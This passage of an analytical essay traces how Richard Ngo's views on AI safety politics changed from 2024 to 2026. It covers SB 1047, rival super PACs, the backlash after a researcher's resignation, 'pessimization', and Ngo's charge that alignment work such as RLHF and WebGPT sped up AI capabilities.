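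Ngo replied that disagreeing in principle is very different from organising. Silicon Valley had quarrelled with the Democrats for a decade before it pushed back in an organised way. He thought Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for innovation could have gone elsewhere, perhaps to a politician like Vivek Ramaswamy, who opposed regulation but had no strong views on AI. When Akash asked for more evidence, Ngo said that no "legible" evidence came to mind. He was relying on impressions from knowing people on both sides.

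Another commenter suspected that e/acc had been looking for lasting disagreements from the start, and that only a promise to leave open source alone forever would have satisfied it. Nobody could have made that promise for everyone, because the safety community couldn't stop individuals from criticizing open source. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had for example compared releasing powerful models to giving everyone nuclear weapons.

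Alliance for the Future is a Washington nonprofit formed in early 2024 to oppose what its founders called the panic around AI. In explaining why they formed it, the founders warned that a "well-funded opposition", with billions of dollars behind it and connections in Washington, London and Brussels, might limit AI to "a small number of well-connected elites". This is close to what Ngo's theory predicts. But they also complained about decades of economic stagnation, rules that would burden ordinary programmers, military weakness and threats to free speech. Their manifesto covers open source in one short section near the end.

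The manifesto supports Ngo's general claim that the community's money and connections helped its opponents recruit. Both the manifesto and the flags give less support to his claim about open source. The slogan on the flags was about chips, and people who rallied against controls on computing power would probably have done so even if safety advocates had said nothing about open weights. Akash is probably right that some fight was coming, though its size may well have depended on what safety advocates proposed.

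### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, co-sponsored it. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Open-source advocates pointed out that a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, but Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill.

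Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

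Newsom's first objection, that the bill left things out, counts against Ngo's advice to leave out about 20% of the problem. But it may not have been decisive. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which covered only developers of the most advanced models and mainly required them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The range of models was still narrow, but the burden on each company was much lighter, which suggests that the burden mattered more than the coverage.

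Partisanship explains very little of this fight. Wiener and Newsom are both Democrats, as are most California legislators. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. But AI was still a minor issue for most voters, so the reviewer could answer that it was not yet prominent enough to divide them by party.

### The industry tries to buy influence

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws.

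If Ngo's theory is right, people should also resist companies that seek political power, so the industry's spending gives the theory a fairer test than the safety community's record alone. Many people did resist. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and Conway came to regret giving money, according to an adviser quoted by Hashim and Irwin. Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards and had received $20 million from Anthropic, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Its organisers, who had an interest in saying so, attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending, as reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

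The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, while the Public First network spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

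*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races in November and lost all three. Wiener, with support from the Public First network, won a seat in Congress. By Gage's count, industry-backed groups had spent $27.9 million by 6 November. Groups favouring safeguards had spent $44.4 million, although that total includes spending by populists who care more about corporate control of AI than about catastrophe.

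These results are limited evidence because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and most of the losing candidates in both networks were Republicans. Gage warns that the effects of the money are hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave.

The spending totals are also a problem for a simple version of Ngo's theory. If resistance depended only on how much influence a group was trying to gain, the side that spent more should have provoked more resistance. Ngo can answer that people judge the effect on the overall balance of power, and that voters saw AI companies as the stronger party. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because testing it requires knowing beforehand whom the public regards as powerful. It also suggests that the safety side could lose its advantage if it came to look like the stronger party. Anton Leicht, in *The flood*, warns that donors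 who put too much new money into the few existing organisations could invite "forceful backlash". Secrecy makes this more likely, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that Public First Action can pass money to super PACs without naming its donors.

Voters also rejected the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The cost explanation fits these votes best, since people who live near a data centre have to put up with the building and its electricity demand whoever owns it. The votes show that ordinary people, too, will organise against burdens that AI imposes on them. But the AI safety community did little to start these disputes, so they are weak evidence on whether its own behaviour causes resistance.

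### After Jacob Coxon resigned

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a Twitter thread, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The thread had 173 million views within about two weeks.

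Researchers had quit over safety before without attracting much attention. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that events earlier in the year had made people ready to listen. He pointed to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Ngo had broadly expected this in 2024, when he wrote that growing capabilities would bring more people into the coalition.

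Attacks on safety groups followed almost at once. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in Model Republic, Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Johnston found that each of these old arguments spiked after the resignation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also just published an essay calling for a slower pace, which Johnston thinks drew attention to METR.

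Much of the material came from accounts with ties to the industry or the White House. Johnston names Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, Alliance for the Future and Innovation Council Action, another industry-linked political group. He also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype. He grants that the safety side has many well-funded groups that deserve scepticism.

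Johnston is not a neutral observer, because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for more transparency from AI companies and that OpenAI has subpoenaed. Model Republic's website links to the Midas Project's accounts. Johnston looked for accounts that were spreading the attacks, so he can show who the prominent attackers were but not what share of all criticism they produced. A simultaneous spike doesn't prove coordination either, because everyone was reacting to the same news.

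A later investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most did not disclose any payment. One post that did disclose payment mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to Leading the Future's main donors.

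All this supports the cost explanation. The companies and their investors had the most to lose from regulation, and groups they funded became very active when it suddenly looked likely. They had also questioned the motives of safety groups long before Coxon resigned. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI suggested that some advocates were serving their own interests or those of hidden billionaires.

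Other critics had their own reasons for objecting to the movement's power. Matthew Petti argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that safety advocates and industry leaders were pushing to keep AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly", which would deprive the public of knowledge and the means to defend itself. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR and similar evaluators as partisans who pose as neutral experts and want to oversee the technology. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a similar charge against the campaign group Humans First. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck had signed the group's founding document, and The Dossier presents this attempt to broaden the coalition as a plot to infiltrate the right.

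The AI researcher Ben Goertzel came closest to the reaction Ngo describes. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt and reported that Coxon had left two months before his equity vested, a costly sign of sincerity. Goertzel still called the resignation part of a well-orchestrated media strategy by an organised ideological group. Coxon's sincerity did not remove his suspicion because he distrusted the network behind Coxon.

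So the costs of regulation seem to largely explain who paid for the attacks and when they came, while Ngo's theory helps explain why the attackers talked about money and hidden networks. They could have argued only that regulation was expensive, but they presumably expected accusations of power-seeking to persuade more people. The community's real wealth and connections made those accusations easier to believe.

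### Is AI becoming a party issue?

The White House joined in by sharing a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. If the LessWrong reviewer is right, we would expect Republican voters to have begun dismissing the issue.

There was little sign of this in the weeks that followed. On 19 September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that a huge majority of each party's voters wanted politicians to go against the AI industry. In mid-October, Hashim wrote that voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation. Polling that Johnston cites suggests AI had gained more public attention in one week than in the past year, so this agreement across parties is evidence against the idea that prominence quickly divides voters. Voters could still split more slowly, since the attacks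 had only just begun, and they can distrust AI companies without trusting the safety movement. Hashim expects Leading the Future to adopt a much more partisan plan for 2028.

The reviewer has a better case about politicians. The Public First network supported candidates from both parties, but the Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost. The wave explains much of this, but the network still has more Democratic allies than Republican ones.

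### More powerful contenders

Ngo's third claim was that struggles over AI would grow and attract people who were better at winning them. The struggles have clearly grown. In 2024 the main fight was over a state bill, and two years later rival networks were spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections.

In the 2024 comments, Ngo worried that e/acc's links to Trump's movement might produce an administration strongly opposed to AI regulation. By September 2026, the White House was also helping to spread attacks on effective altruism. This made it a far stronger opponent than the anonymous accounts of 2022, but does not show that e/acc had won it over.

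Private contenders have been less impressive. Leading the Future lost its competitive general-election races, and the $100 million promised by Innovation Council Action had not arrived in time for the hardest-fought primaries, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*. At least in electoral politics, the newcomers of 2026 had plenty of money but were not especially skilled, and safety advocates did better than they had in 2024.

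## How Ngo's view changed by 2026

When Ngo wrote his 2024 post, he worked at OpenAI and mainly wanted his colleagues to stop alarming outsiders. By 2026, he had left the company and no longer thought the AI safety community deserved the trust it was asking for.

### A movement large enough to do harm

Ngo broadened his criticism in a 2024 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, which he published in March 2025. He divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. In the first, which lasted until about 2013, people mostly worked out their ideas. In the second, they mobilised, setting up funders and research teams. In the third, their actions began to affect whole countries. One of his examples was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent effective altruist.

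Funders in the second wave practised "hits-based giving", backing many risky projects in the hope that a few huge successes would make up for the failures. This works when the possible losses are limited. A funder who makes ten grants of $1 million can lose at most $10 million, so one great success easily makes up for nine failures. But someone who helps write a bad AI law can leave the world much worse off than if they had done nothing, and no budget limits that harm. Ngo therefore said that a movement acting at this scale has to make sure its effects are good, as well as trying to make them large.

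Ngo used environmentalism as a warning. He told the audience that environmentalists had "caused climate change" by blocking nuclear power, but asked listeners to take such claims about 80% as strongly as he put them. Even that seems too strong, since people burned coal and oil for many reasons besides opposition to nuclear power. He could imagine AI safety advocates doing similar damage by blocking open source, which might delay research into how models work, or by centralising control of AI, which might make an AI takeover easier.

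Ngo thought that rules of conduct could not prevent this because politics has too few clear boundaries, so he wanted people of good character who do "the right things for the right reasons". He did not want guilt-ridden people with a heavy sense of duty in charge of sensitive work. He had made a similar complaint in 2024 about people who feel they must "ensure" a good outcome.

He also contrasted two fears about AI. Some people fear anarchy, in which too many others get hold of dangerous AI, so they want somebody to control it. Others fear the concentrated power of whoever ends up with that control. The two fears often support opposite policies. If a company keeps its model weights secret, for example, terrorists can't use them, but the company becomes more powerful. Ngo called for checks and balances to limit that power. One reader replied that the American left fears concentrated power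 too. A coalition for checks and balances could therefore draw on both parties.

Ngo pictured the AI safety community as first responders. Firefighters and paramedics prepare for emergencies and act quickly when one comes, but they don't run the city and need little power to be useful. The comparison fits his earlier advice to value competence under stress.

### Pessimization

Ngo generalized the warning about environmentalists into an idea he calls "pessimization", a group's tendency to bring about the opposite of its stated goal. He thinks it is common among activists. His examples include the Bolsheviks, who overthrew a small ruling class and created an even smaller and more tyrannical one, and the AI safety community, which gave rise to several of the companies it considers reckless.

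A forum essay, *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, argues that the word explains very little. Activists often lose because they take on hard problems against strong opponents. They sometimes make mistakes, and opportunists sometimes borrow their slogans. In each case, observers will find activists close to the damage, even if it would have happened without them.

The essay gives the example of campaigners who want to stop an oil refinery on a wetland because they care about carbon emissions. To win, they may need allies who simply love the countryside. Later, a green-energy company buys farmland for solar panels, and those allies oppose it. The campaigners have strengthened an enemy of clean energy, but without these allies they might have lost the first fight. The essay therefore compares activists with whoever would have taken their place. It suggests that without the AI safety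 community, the people thinking about advanced AI would have been optimistic futurists who barely noticed the risks.

The essay also warns that the word could demoralise people who try to do something difficult, while people who don't try congratulate themselves on not making anything worse.

Ngo agreed that this was a danger. He compared pessimization to "Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for the forces that trap people in outcomes nobody wants. A critic could also call each example of Moloch an ordinary failure. Ngo had criticised the Moloch idea for comparing the real world with an imaginary one where everybody coordinates perfectly, which is close to the essay's criticism of him. He concluded that people shouldn't use either idea as a direct guide to action, since a group whose main aim was to avoid pessimizing would probably break up as its members accused each other. He presented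 virtue as the remedy, and would rather people told each other to be virtuous. He was also trying to describe the mechanisms more formally, and said that failing to do so would count against the concept.

The essay then offered a version both sides could mostly accept. Activists work among adversaries, so a small mistake can do them far more harm than it would elsewhere, and if the concept is right, virtue protects against most such mistakes. This version is better because someone could in principle check it. To show that pessimization is more than bad luck, Ngo would have to find that movements backfire more often than we would expect from their difficulties alone. A list of famous disasters can't show this, because people remember movements that backfired spectacularly and forget the many that achieved nothing.

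### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

In 2026 Ngo applied the idea to his own field, alignment research, in *What just happened?*, a planned sequence of five essays. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ngo says the field's plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. He argues that people working under the name of alignment instead did a great deal to speed up capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

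His most detailed example begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train the model to give answers people prefer. Researchers including Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike saw this as a step towards supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for humans to check unaided. They and their colleagues began with simple behaviours in toy environments and moved on to language models. This work led to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that was much better at following instructions. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done almost the same engineering.

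By 2021 John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was working on WebGPT, a system that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him arguing that this was alignment research because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, commenting on the essay, recalled telling everyone involved that this was "obviously not a good theory of impact".

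WebGPT already used a question-and-answer format and was trained from human feedback, but its browsing was unreliable. One researcher described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT used much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. ChatGPT's launch in 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

Ngo doesn't remember the team's safety justification for the launch, but he expects they thought somebody else would do it if they didn't. The most likely competitors were other researchers who also said they were motivated by alignment and justified their work in the same way. If so, each group treated the others' behaviour as fixed when they could have talked to one another. Ngo calls this a colossal failure of coordination.

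The contribution of human feedback is less clear. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubted this, because OpenAI had reported that people preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback to one over 100 times larger trained without it. Beth Barnes, another researcher, noted that the smaller model had probably learned the tastes of the particular people who judged it. Ngo later conceded that this could greatly reduce the smaller model's advantage, but he still thought Christiano should have discussed the result.

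When a commenter recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised some of OpenAI's early research on human feedback, Ngo said this might move him further towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that turned out badly. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky had mainly liked the researchers' attempt to measure how the method broke down under pressure, so his praise was not a general endorsement.

Ngo tells similar stories about DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds this absurd, because Anthropic was creating the kind of system that would then need aligning. He doesn't show how much later powerful AI would have arrived without these people,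 but he makes a strong case that outsiders could learn very little from the label "alignment" about what the work would do.

### The argument for hurrying

People in the field often defended faster progress by pointing to "overhangs". They argued that if researchers held back while chips became cheaper and more plentiful, somebody might later use all those chips at once and produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Moving sooner would use up the easy gains, making later progress more gradual and giving society more time to react.

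Ngo objects that people used this argument to justify accelerating whatever they already wanted to, and assumed that something else would limit progress later. Some defended better algorithms and others more investment. Once safety advocates find reasons to speed up every ingredient of AI progress, nothing is left to slow it down.

A commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument, which is about the speed of progress at a given level of capability. In an invented example, hurrying brings nearly dangerous AI in 2028, 24 months before it becomes dangerous, while waiting brings it in 2032, six months before. Hurrying gives researchers 18 more months with the systems they most need to study, but four fewer years to prepare before those systems arrive. That could be worthwhile if research on earlier systems is nearly useless, but not if people could have used the four years well. The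 argument is coherent, though it depends on a judgement about how useful those years would be, and people can very easily bias that judgement towards the answer their employer would like.

### Losing the right to ask for power

Ngo concludes that alignment researchers have forfeited any moral claim to seek power for the good of others. He objects that they set out to do one thing, did something close to the opposite, and held no one accountable. He doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress was bad for the world, and he thinks alignment researchers are more earnest about their impact than any other community of similar size. He would still accept power going to people who care about alignment if they were honest about it and had enough integrity to handle it.

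He includes himself in the criticism. Rereading an old post that questioned the community's silence about AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he had been afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he was horrified by "how sycophantic my past self was". He says money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While he was there, Sam Altman argued that moving quickly would reduce the danger of an overhang of unused chips. Ngo took this at face value until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to increase the supply of chips by building more factories.

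A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described similar caution there. From 2018, staff guided researchers to dismiss extinction risk as science-fiction alarmism when asked about it. Relaxing this guidance took months of internal advocacy.

Ngo is now more enthusiastic about the movement to pause or stop AI than about the rest of the alignment community, because people in the movement have the courage to oppose AI companies openly. But he doubts that they understand politics well enough to tell which of their strategies would lead to extreme concentration of power. He can easily imagine politicians passing a "Pause AI" bill that actually lets only one party, or the president's favourite company, keep developing it. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group had always asked for verifiable, enforceable international agreements to restrict computing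 power, and avoided taking sides between parties or nations. This approach would reduce the danger Ngo describes, though campaigners have little control over how legislators use their slogan.

### Compared with what?

Many replies to Ngo dispute what would have happened otherwise. One reader suggested that alignment researchers had advanced capabilities more than alignment because capabilities were much easier to advance, especially when AI systems were weak. Drawing attention to AGI was also bound to inspire some people to build it. On this view, the poor results don't prove that anyone made a mistake, because there may have been no better option.

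Another reader thought the world was better off with Anthropic than with whatever company would have taken its place, because Anthropic had done some good alignment research, took the risk of an AI takeover seriously and would probably support efforts to pause. Ngo saw a danger of circular reasoning, in which a company decides that it is good for the world because good people run it, refuses to give up ground for that reason, and keeps postponing the benefits that were supposed to justify its power. He would feel significantly better about Anthropic if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment.

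Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how humans can supervise advanced AI, took the charge seriously. He said he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, so he would have to change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had assumed the benefits were close to zero. Today's models could do a lot of damage and mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in language people can monitor. Marks thought alignment work had probably contributed to this.

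Ngo answered that things had gone better than expected mostly through luck, and that nobody could reliably tell what would have happened otherwise. If that is true, neither side can show whether the researchers did more harm than good. His case then depends on whether they reasoned honestly and corrected themselves in public. This is a narrower charge, but it matters a great deal for a community that asks others to trust its judgement.

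Wei Dai, one of the earliest contributors to LessWrong, thought Ngo had blamed too much on money and prestige. He thinks humans are simply very bad at strategy and philosophy. He pointed out that MIRI, which Ngo praises for its clear thinking, had planned to have a small team build a self-improving AI, with perhaps a single philosopher to help get its values right. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve the underlying theory, and MIRI never got past it. That is a fair defence of the plan's effects but a weaker one of MIRI's judgement. If Dai is right, the community would still often choose bad strategies after the bad incentives were removed.

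### Norms for people who want to be trusted

Ngo suggests that people should act as if they were also choosing for many others, since others will copy them and often reason in similar ways. Someone who thinks like this would be less likely to join a dangerous company to make it slightly safer, because hundreds of people making the same choice would give the company a skilled workforce.

He also wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to acknowledge when those beliefs are wrong. Ngo argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic would not push capabilities forward, outsiders and employees could have responded properly when it began to do so. Ngo also wants people to show that they will sometimes give up money, prestige or power. As an example, he originally contrasted MIRI's willingness to keep its research private with Amodei's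 supposed refusal to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale. He retracted the claim about Amodei after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

Ngo wants individuals to demand honest conversations about the past and use what they learn to decide whom to work for, fund and associate with, with no central body enforcing any of this.

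Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, doubted that such restraint could last. In early 2023 his group had discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write down intermediate thoughts. The group published none of these ideas and went back to theory. Nobody gave them credit for holding back, and they struggled to keep staff and raise money. Kulveit also noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples of integrity, became well known by joining OpenAI and then leaving in protest. A wiser Kokotajlo who had never joined would probably have had a much smaller audience.

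Ngo accepted that his prestige and money from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of his advice. But he hoped to persuade a small group that would reward restraint, and he was content for it to exclude people who couldn't bear to give up status. Such a group would help with morale, but it would still have to influence companies and governments that don't share its norms.

Another commenter therefore wanted the community to work with money and power. It would keep an intellectual branch with high standards, and build political and financial branches to sell that branch's ideas to legislators, insurers and executives. The commenter argued that even a flawed regulator has more effect than a blog post with better norms, and that turning inwards would waste the best opportunity yet for legislation. This is a strong objection to Ngo's remedy, but the proposal assumes that the intellectual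 branch could keep authority over the people with the money. Ngo's history of the three companies is largely about researchers who failed to keep that authority.

### What he kept and what he gave up

Ngo has consistently distrusted plans that depend on the planners gaining power. In 2024 he thought an "internal alarm bell" drove people to seek control, and in 2026 he blamed fear and the wish to save the world. He is also still wary of banning open weights. He thinks a ban might restrain terrorists while helping companies and governments concentrate power, though he doesn't say that it would be bad.

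In 2024 Ngo argued that outsiders would resist even an honest group with sound policies, so the AI safety community should seek less power to avoid a damaging fight. By 2026 he thought the community's own record was a reason not to trust it with power, even if nobody resisted.

He also became much less hopeful about a broad coalition. The 2024 post had looked forward to more people joining as AI advanced. Two years later, he listed four current strategies that he thought likely to repeat old mistakes, in a passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*. They included trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously and trusting Anthropic too much. He had also begun to separate himself from the community in practical ways. In *ricraz's Shortform*, he reported giving away about $360,000 of his own money after selling some of his OpenAI shares. He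 no longer thought of himself as donating "on behalf of the AI safety community".

Ngo changed most in how he treats powerful people inside the field. He once stayed quiet for fear of alienating OpenAI, and in 2024 he wrote about the community without naming any scandal or culprit. In 2026 he named colleagues, questioned their motives and asked them to account for their actions. This risks creating some of the "us vs them" hostility he warned about. But it also addresses a problem he identified in 2024, that outsiders can't see whether a group's motives are sincere. Members who criticise their own leaders when they have something to lose give outsiders some evidence of that sincerity.
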